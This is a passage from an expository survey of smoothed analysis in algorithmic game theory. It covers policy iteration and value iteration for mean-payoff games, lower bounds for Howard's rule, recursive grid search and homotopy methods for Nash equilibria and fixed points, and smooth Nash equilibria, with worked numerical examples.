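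The example graph is not ergodic, because each player can stay at their own vertex. But both vertices have the value 2, so the equations still have a solution, u_A = 0 and u_B = 3. The edge from A to B misses equality by 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, and the loop at B also misses by 1. The largest |r_ij − λ| is 5 − 2 = 3, so Δ = 3.

The margin of an unused edge is the distance between its payoff and a cutoff, the payoff at which the edge's owner would start using it. For the edge from A to B the cutoff is −1, because with that payoff moving back and forth would also average 2. The cutoff depends only on the other payoffs, so one can fix those first and then draw the noise on the edge itself. With 40 edges and uniform noise of size 0.01, the probability that at least one payoff lies within 10^-5 of its cutoff is at most 4%. The condition number is therefore likely to be small for any base instance.

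Loff and Skomra then proved that, if

γ > 1 − 1/(6n²Δ),

the discounted game has the same unique optimal policies as the mean-payoff game. For n = 2 and Δ = 3, the formula gives 0.986, against the true threshold of 2/3. Their algorithm runs policy iteration with a discount factor that rises step by step. It takes polynomial time with high probability under Gaussian noise, and also under any independent noise whose density is not too concentrated.

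### Every graph, and the expected running time

Two independent papers from October 2026 removed the restriction to ergodic graphs. On other graphs, the value can depend on the starting vertex. If the loop at B had payoff 3 instead of 1, the value of the example would be 2 from A and 3 from B. When the values differ, the analysis must also show that they are rarely almost equal.

The old argument fails here because a payoff can be part of several such comparisons, and increasing it can increase a value that has to stay above one vertex's value and below another's. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, solved this with noise whose density changes only gradually, an idea from the recent simplex proofs. The payoffs for which a given pair of policies is optimal form a cone. If the cone is shifted slightly inwards, every point of the shifted copy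 is at a safe distance from the original cone's boundary. The density hardly changes over this short distance, so the copy keeps almost all of the cone's probability. This works for all the cones at once, so almost every noisy game is well conditioned.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, compared the values of vertices directly. Suppose vertex v has a higher value than vertex v'. If Min plays well, play from v' cannot reach the cycle on which play from v ends, since otherwise Max would go there. Changing a payoff on this cycle therefore shifts the value of v by at least 1/n of the change and does not change the value of v'. With noise of density at most φ, the two values differ by a nonzero amount below B with probability at most 2Bmnφ.

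Their algorithm solves the game for the discount factors 0, 0.632, 0.865, 0.950 and so on, dividing 1 − γ by e each time. After each run it checks whether the policies are also optimal for the target discount factor. In the example with a target of 0.9, Min moves to B in the first two runs, and the check fails. At 0.865 Min stays at A, the check succeeds and the algorithm stops. If the check fails about n·ln n times, the algorithm runs ordinary policy iteration on the original game.

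This last resort turns a high-probability bound into a bound on the expected time. Suppose the best policies settle down only when 1/(1 − γ) reaches X. The probability that X exceeds x falls roughly like K/x, where K is a polynomial in m, n and φ. Each doubling of x then adds a similar amount to the average of X, so the average has no useful limit. But policy iteration never repeats a policy and there are at most n^n of them, so only about n·log2 n doublings count. The expected number of rounds comes out below

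324·m·ln n · 92m²n²(φ + 1) · 3(1 + 1/θ) · (n·ln m)³,

where θ measures how fast the noise's tails fall off. For uniform noise of size sigma, φ is 1/(2·sigma) and θ is 1/sigma. With 10 vertices, 40 edges and a sigma of 0.01, the bound is about 3 × 10^18, far above the million or so pairs of policies that exist if every vertex has four edges. With 100 vertices and 400 edges, it is 3 × 10^27 against 10^60 pairs.

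Loff and Skomra's new paper also covers value iteration, which their first paper had left open. Value iteration computes the value of a game of t rounds from that of t − 1 rounds, and divides by t. In the example, the value at A after 100 rounds is 198, an average of 1.98. To get exact policies, they apply refined versions of this update to the equations for λ and u. A solution with error epsilon is an exact solution of a game whose payoffs differ from the original by at most epsilon, and in a well-conditioned game such a small change does not affect the optimal policies. Their fastest version needs on the order of n + n²Δ rounds.

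### Random moves and Howard's rule

Howard's rule can remain slow under noise when transitions are random. In a Markov decision process, a single player chooses an action in each state, and the action determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022) constructs such problems with N states on which Howard's rule takes at least 2^Ω(N^(1/3)) rounds, even after any change of up to 1/N to the nonzero rewards and probabilities.

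Their construction makes policy iteration count in binary. A chain of states, each with actions 0 and 1, stores the digits, and the method passes through every number from all zeros to all ones. Howard's rule would normally switch every improvable digit at once, so extra states delay each digit until all lower ones have become 1.

An earlier example by John Fearnley also counted in binary, but it used exponentially large and small numbers that noise destroys. Christ and Yannakakis replaced them with groups of states that produce the same effect from ordinary numbers. For example, a chain of 40 steps that each succeed with probability 1/2 succeeds as a whole about once in 10^12 attempts. Raising or lowering every probability by 1% changes that figure by a factor of at most about 1.5, but noise of size 0.01 would swamp a probability of 10^-12 written directly into the input. In a deterministic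 mean-payoff game, payoffs are only averaged over at most n edges, so tiny differences have to come from the payoffs themselves, where noise removes them.

The noise also leaves zeros unchanged, unlike the noise in the simplex theorem. Christ and Yannakakis defend this choice with the example of a player trying to reach a target state. If the noise gave every impossible transition a small positive probability, every policy would eventually reach the target and the problem would become trivial.

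The lower bound applies to one rule, not to the problems themselves, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. It leaves open whether other ways of improving a policy do better. For deterministic one-player problems, researchers had conjectured that Howard's rule needs at most as many rounds as there are edges. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) refutes this with problems on which the rule takes exponentially many rounds, even with four actions per state. This worst-case result does not conflict with the smoothed bounds, which hold for noisy payoffs and a method that gradually raises the discount factor.

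### Worst-case algorithms in 2026

The complexity of the two-player games was a famous open problem. The games belong to both NP and coNP, which usually suggests that a problem is easy, but the best known algorithms took more than quasi-polynomial time. By 7 October 2026 the *OpenAI Math Collection* listed quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. In a parity game, the winner depends on whether the largest label that keeps recurring is even or odd. In November OpenAI gave a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, which Kalai lists among that month's results. In these games the players take turns and chance may choose the next vertex, so the deterministic games are a special case.

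Until then, smoothed analysis had provided the strongest evidence that these games are tractable, and that evidence proved correct. Loff and Skomra had noted in 2024 that researchers expect naturally hard problems to stay hard on random inputs, and that these games are not hard on such inputs. For bimatrix games, smoothed analysis instead suggests intractability, since they remain PPAD-hard under noise.

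The smoothed theorems now explain why an older and simpler method is fast, as Spielman and Teng's theorem always has. They also give information about individual games that a worst-case algorithm does not. For an ergodic graph with 10 vertices, 40 edges and uniform noise of size 0.01, Loff and Skomra's first paper implies that, with probability at least 0.9, every payoff can change by up to 6 × 10^-7 without changing the policies that solve the equations. A user who knows the payoffs to seven digits can then trust the computed policies.

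Policy iteration is fast in practice on one-player problems with random moves, but its speed is still unexplained. Christ and Yannakakis's theorem rules out small errors in the rewards and probabilities as the reason Howard's rule performs well.

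## Faster exponential algorithms and a weaker kind of equilibrium

Unless PPAD is contained in RP, no algorithm finds equilibria of general games in smoothed polynomial time. Noise could still make exponential algorithms faster, and a weaker kind of equilibrium could be easier to find. Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, looked for faster exponential algorithms.

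### Noise with bounded density

The games have m players with n actions each. Given any mixed strategies, the expected payoffs of every player's actions against them form a list of mn numbers between 0 and 1. The model requires the noise to spread this list widely enough that, whatever the strategies, its probability density never exceeds M^(mn) for some fixed number M.

This condition holds if each action has a random cost to the player who takes it, whatever the others do. In a bimatrix game, these costs add one random number to each row of A and one to each column of B. If the costs are uniform between −sigma and sigma, M is 1/(2·sigma).

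Independent errors on every payoff fit the model badly. Against an opponent who mixes evenly over n actions, the error in an action's expected payoff is the average of n independent errors, so it is only about sigma/√n in size. M therefore grows like √n for two players and like n^((m−1)/2) for m players.

Under the density condition, a deterministic algorithm always returns an epsilon-approximate equilibrium. The expected number of times it computes such a list of payoffs is at most

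(1 + ⌈log2(4m/epsilon)⌉) · (C·m·M)^(mn)

for some constant C. If m and M are constant, this is log(1/epsilon)·2^O(n). Attias and colleagues compare it with four algorithms that need no noise.

| Algorithm | Games | Running time for a constant number of players |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the polynomial conditions for an equilibrium | all | log(1/epsilon)·n^O(n) |
| Exhaustive grid search | all | (1/epsilon)^O(n) |
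| Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's sampling | all | 2^O((log n)^2/epsilon^2) |
| Lipton and Markakis's algebraic algorithm | all | 2^O(n)·poly(log(1/epsilon)) |
| Recursive grid search | noisy, with constant M | log(1/epsilon)·2^O(n) |

The new bound clearly improves on the first two rows. Sampling is still faster for large games if epsilon is fixed. The gain over the algebraic algorithm is small, since that algorithm is also exponential only in n and needs no noise. For two players, trying every pair of supports already finds an exact equilibrium in time 2^O(n). With three or more players, the equal-earnings conditions contain products of different players' probabilities, so a linear program cannot solve them.

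The new bound also gets much worse as the noise shrinks. With three players, 20 actions each and a sigma of 0.01, M is 50 and M^(mn) is about 10^102. The bounds for the simplex method grow like a fixed power of 1/sigma, while here the exponent is the total number of actions. When every payoff has its own independent error, the bound becomes log(1/epsilon)·n^O(n), which is no better than the first row.

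The hardness results also hold with random costs. These costs change each payoff by at most sigma, so the approximation lemma for noisy games still applies. The problem stays PPAD-hard under randomised reductions when the costs shrink polynomially, and Rubinstein's conditional quasi-polynomial lower bound still holds for some constant sigma. That lower bound is far below the 2^O(n) upper bound.

### Recursive grid search

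An anonymous reviewer suggested the idea behind the algorithm, which can be explained in one dimension. Let F map the interval from −1 to 1 to itself, and suppose that F(x) never changes more than L times as fast as x. If a fixed point lies within r of a grid point y, then F(y) lies within L·r of that fixed point, so the gap between F(y) and y is at most (1 + L)·r. A grid point with a larger gap has no fixed point within r, so the algorithm can drop it. Each round halves r, which is also the grid spacing, and then tests only the new grid points within 3r of a point kept in the previous round.

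For F(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x, L is 0.5 and the fixed point is 0.2.

| Round | Spacing r | Largest allowed gap | Points tested | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 8 | 0 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 9 | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.09375 | 9 | 0.1875 and 0.25 |

Every later round also tests nine points and keeps two. After 11 rounds the gap is below 0.001, and the search has tested 94 points. The full grid with that spacing has 4,097 points.

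An adversary can choose F to make the test almost useless. For example, let F(x) be x + 0.0005, cut off at −0.9 and 0.9. Its only fixed point is 0.9, and L is 1. In round 11 the allowed gap is about 0.001, so nearly all of the roughly 3,700 grid points between −0.9 and 0.9 pass.

Now add one random number, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, to all values of F. Along the whole stretch, the gap changes from 0.0005 to about the size of that number, and it stays within the allowed range with a probability of about 1%. The average number of points kept on the stretch falls to about 36. In round 12 the grid has twice as many points and each is half as likely to pass, so the average is again about 36. (In one dimension, one could simply keep halving an interval on which F(x) − x changes sign, but this does not work for general maps in more dimensions.)

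In n dimensions, halving r multiplies the number of grid points by 2^n. But each of the n coordinates of F(y) − y must then fall in a range half as wide, so each point is about 2^n times less likely to pass. The bound on the expected number of points per round therefore does not depend on r, and the number of rounds grows only as log(1/epsilon). With three dimensions, an L of 1, a random shift from a ball of radius 0.1 and an accuracy of 10^-6, the bound is about 4 × 10^11 evaluations, even with the proof's loose constants, while the full grid has about 2 × 10^20 points.

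For games, the search tries every combination of supports and lays a grid over the strategies that use them. It keeps a grid point only if the actions in each player's support earn nearly the same and no other action earns noticeably more. Each round halves both the grid spacing and the payoff tolerance. If the supports leave R probabilities free, each round multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^R and requires R payoffs to agree twice as closely. Random costs shift the payoff of each action separately, which makes such near-ties unlikely.

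Grid points close enough to an exact equilibrium always pass the test, so the search always succeeds, and the noise affects only its speed. With three players and an epsilon of 10^-6, the search takes at most 25 rounds for each combination of supports, and there are fewer than 2^(3n) combinations.

### Following a path to a fixed point

People usually solve smooth fixed-point problems of moderate size with homotopy methods, which gradually deform an easy problem into the hard one and follow the solution as it moves. Researchers had already proved polynomial bounds on the average and smoothed running time for systems of polynomial equations. For general smooth maps, they knew that the path leads to a solution but had no bound on the running time. *Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) bounds the running time of a path-following method under Gaussian noise, and its 2026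 revision does the same for the standard homotopy method from the 1970s.

The method solves variational inequalities, which include fixed-point problems. A map F attaches an arrow to every point of the n-dimensional ball of radius 1 around the origin. A solution is a point whose arrow has length 0, or a point on the surface whose arrow points straight outwards. To find a fixed point of a map G, one sets F(x) = G(x) − x. The method follows the solutions of

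(1 − t)·x = t·F(x)/a,

where a is a scaling constant. At t = 0 the only solution is the origin. Further along the path, F(x) is a positive multiple of x, so the arrow points directly away from the origin. The path ends either at t = 1, where F(x) = 0, or on the surface, so its end is always a solution.

In the earlier example with G(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x, F(x) is 0.3 − 1.5x and a is 3.3. The path starts at x = 0, passes 0.0625 at t = 0.5 and 0.161 at t = 0.9, and reaches the fixed point 0.2 at t = 1. For other maps, t may have to decrease along part of the path.

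Each step of the method has two parts. The predictor moves a short distance along the path's tangent, which leaves the path slightly, and the corrector uses one Newton step at right angles to return close to it. The method can be slow if the path is exponentially long, or if it bends so sharply or comes so close to another branch that only tiny steps are safe. A number θ measures how far the path stays from singular points, and the step length has to be proportional to the smaller of θ and epsilon.

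A point (x, t) has n + 1 coordinates. Lying on the path imposes n conditions and being singular imposes two more, so the path has a singular point only by coincidence. Noise therefore makes a tiny θ unlikely, and with probability at least 1 − p, θ is at least p/C^n for some constant C.

A count much like the one for the grid search bounds the expected length of the path. Dividing the space of all (x, t) into cells of width δ gives about C^n/δ^(n+1) cells. With the noise, each cell contains a solution with probability at most about C^n·δ^n, so the expected number of cells containing part of the path is at most about C^n/δ, for a larger C. If δ is small compared with θ, the path is nearly straight inside a cell and has a length of at most about 4δ there. The factors of δ cancel, so the expected length is at most C^n.

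With probability at least 1 − p, the method finds an epsilon-approximate solution in time

2^O(n) · poly(1/p) / epsilon.

This guarantee is weaker than the grid search's. An accuracy of 10^-6 multiplies the bound by a million instead of about 20. The derivatives of F must also change gradually, and the noise must randomise both the values and the derivatives, for example by adding a random linear map and a random shift. The bound contains a term in 1/p^2, so it does not imply a finite expected running time.

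One can also use the method on an exact map by adding noise of size proportional to epsilon. The running time is then (1/epsilon)^O(n), as in exhaustive search.

### A lower bound that noise does not remove

Both algorithms for fixed points take time exponential in n, and noise cannot change that. Rubinstein's 2016 paper on two-player games also constructs n-dimensional maps on which any algorithm that learns about the map only by evaluating it needs 2^Ω(n) evaluations, even for constant accuracy. Attias and colleagues transferred these maps to the ball and shifted all their values by a random amount of at most sigma. An approximate fixed point of the shifted map is also one of the original map, with at most sigma more error. If sigma is a small constant, an algorithm that solved the noisy map in fewer evaluations would also solve the original, so the 2^Ω(n) bound also holds under noise.

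Noise therefore reduces (1/epsilon)^O(n) to log(1/epsilon)·2^O(n), and the remaining exponential factor is necessary. The maps that prove this lower bound have kinks, and the 2025 version left open whether the bound extends to the smooth maps that the homotopy method needs. The lower bound does not apply to games, because an algorithm for a game can read all the payoffs.

Randomising the algorithm helps much less than adding random noise to the input. On a grid with N points per side in d dimensions, a deterministic algorithm needs about N^(d−1) evaluations to find a fixed point. Teng proved in *Paths Beyond Local Search* that a randomised algorithm needs nearly as many. Randomisation helps more in finding a local optimum, where it reduces the number of evaluations from N^(d−1) to about N^(d/2). With 100 points per side and six dimensions, the number falls from 10^10 to about 10^6.

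### Smooth Nash equilibria

In *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023) changed the definition of equilibrium and added no noise to the payoffs. The adversary can choose any game, and "smooth" refers to the players' strategies.

For a number s between 1/n and 1, a strategy is s-smooth if it plays no action with probability above 1/(s·n). (Daskalakis and colleagues call this number sigma, but it does not measure noise.) A strategy pair is a smooth Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to an s-smooth strategy, and an epsilon-approximate one if neither can gain more than epsilon this way. With s = 1/n, the limit on each probability is 1, which gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. With s = 1, the only permitted deviation is to play all actions equally often.

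With 100 actions and s = 0.1, a deviation has to spread over at least 10 actions. Suppose one action would earn 1, nine others 0.5 and the rest 0. The best permitted deviation earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A player who earns 0.55 satisfies the condition, even though always playing the best action would earn 1. An advantage that depends on a few special actions thus has little effect on whether the condition holds.

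A weak smooth equilibrium requires only the deviations to be s-smooth, while a strong one also requires the players' own strategies to be s-smooth. Strong smooth equilibria always exist, because they are the equilibria of the game in which players can use only s-smooth strategies.

If s, epsilon and the number of players are constant, approximate smooth equilibria can be found in polynomial time. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm needs samples of size proportional to log n because the estimated payoffs of all n actions must be accurate at once. An s-smooth deviation averages over at least s·n actions, so a few bad estimates hardly matter. Samples of size proportional to log(1/s)/epsilon^2 are enough, however many actions there are. For two players, trying every pair of such samples takes time n^O(log(1/s)/epsilon^2).

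An algorithm can find a weak equilibrium without reading the whole game. An s-smooth strategy plays each action at most 1/s times as often as uniform play would, so a large enough random selection of actions is very likely to contain a sample from a strong equilibrium, and that sample forms a weak equilibrium. The algorithm searches the selection for a weak equilibrium and estimates the best s-smooth deviation from a second random selection. The number of payoffs it reads does not depend on n, whereas the number needed to find an ordinary approximate equilibrium grows almost as fast as n^2.

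Strong equilibria take longer to find, because each strategy has to use at least s·n actions. Even in a game with a single player, an algorithm must read a number of payoffs proportional to n to choose these actions well. Daskalakis and colleagues find a strong equilibrium in polynomial time by going through the weak equilibria with small samples. For each, they use a linear program to look for s-smooth strategies that earn nearly the same payoffs.

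The problem becomes hard again if either parameter shrinks like a power of 1/n. For s = 1/6 and an epsilon that shrinks this way, finding even a weak smooth equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The proof uses Chen, Deng and Teng's games, in which the actions form K pairs and each player chooses each pair with probability close to 1/K. Suppose a player could gain by switching to a single action. That switch is not s-smooth, but the player can instead choose the action with probability 1/K and otherwise keep the old strategy. This new strategy is s-smooth, because no action has a probability much above 2/K and the limit is 3/K, and it gives the player 1/K of the gain. A smooth equilibrium of such a game is therefore an ordinary approximate equilibrium with an error at most about K times larger.

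Rubinstein's bound also applies when epsilon is constant and s shrinks, because one can copy the actions. For example, making 100 copies of each action in a game with 100 actions gives a game with 10,000. With s = 0.01, each action in the large game can have probability at most 0.01, but a player can still put all the probability on one original action by spreading it over the 100 copies. Finding a smooth equilibrium of the large game is therefore about as hard as finding an ordinary one of the small game.

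**Why players might accept lower payoffs.** Economists study players who misjudge their payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player adds random errors to the expected payoffs and picks the action with the highest total. For the most common error distribution, and under mild conditions on s, a player who chooses this way earns no more than the best s-smooth strategy would. Algorithms can find a correlated equilibrium of any game in polynomial time, but correlated equilibria need someone to send the players private signals, whereas players in a smooth equilibrium choose independently.

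*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) mentions another tractable replacement for Nash equilibrium, in which players care about risk as well as expected payoff and their strategies must stay within certain bounds. For zero-sum games, Anagnostides and Sandholm suspect that smooth equilibria would improve the factor κ, which affects the speed of gradient methods. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether a similar, economically sensible relaxation would make market equilibria easier to compute.
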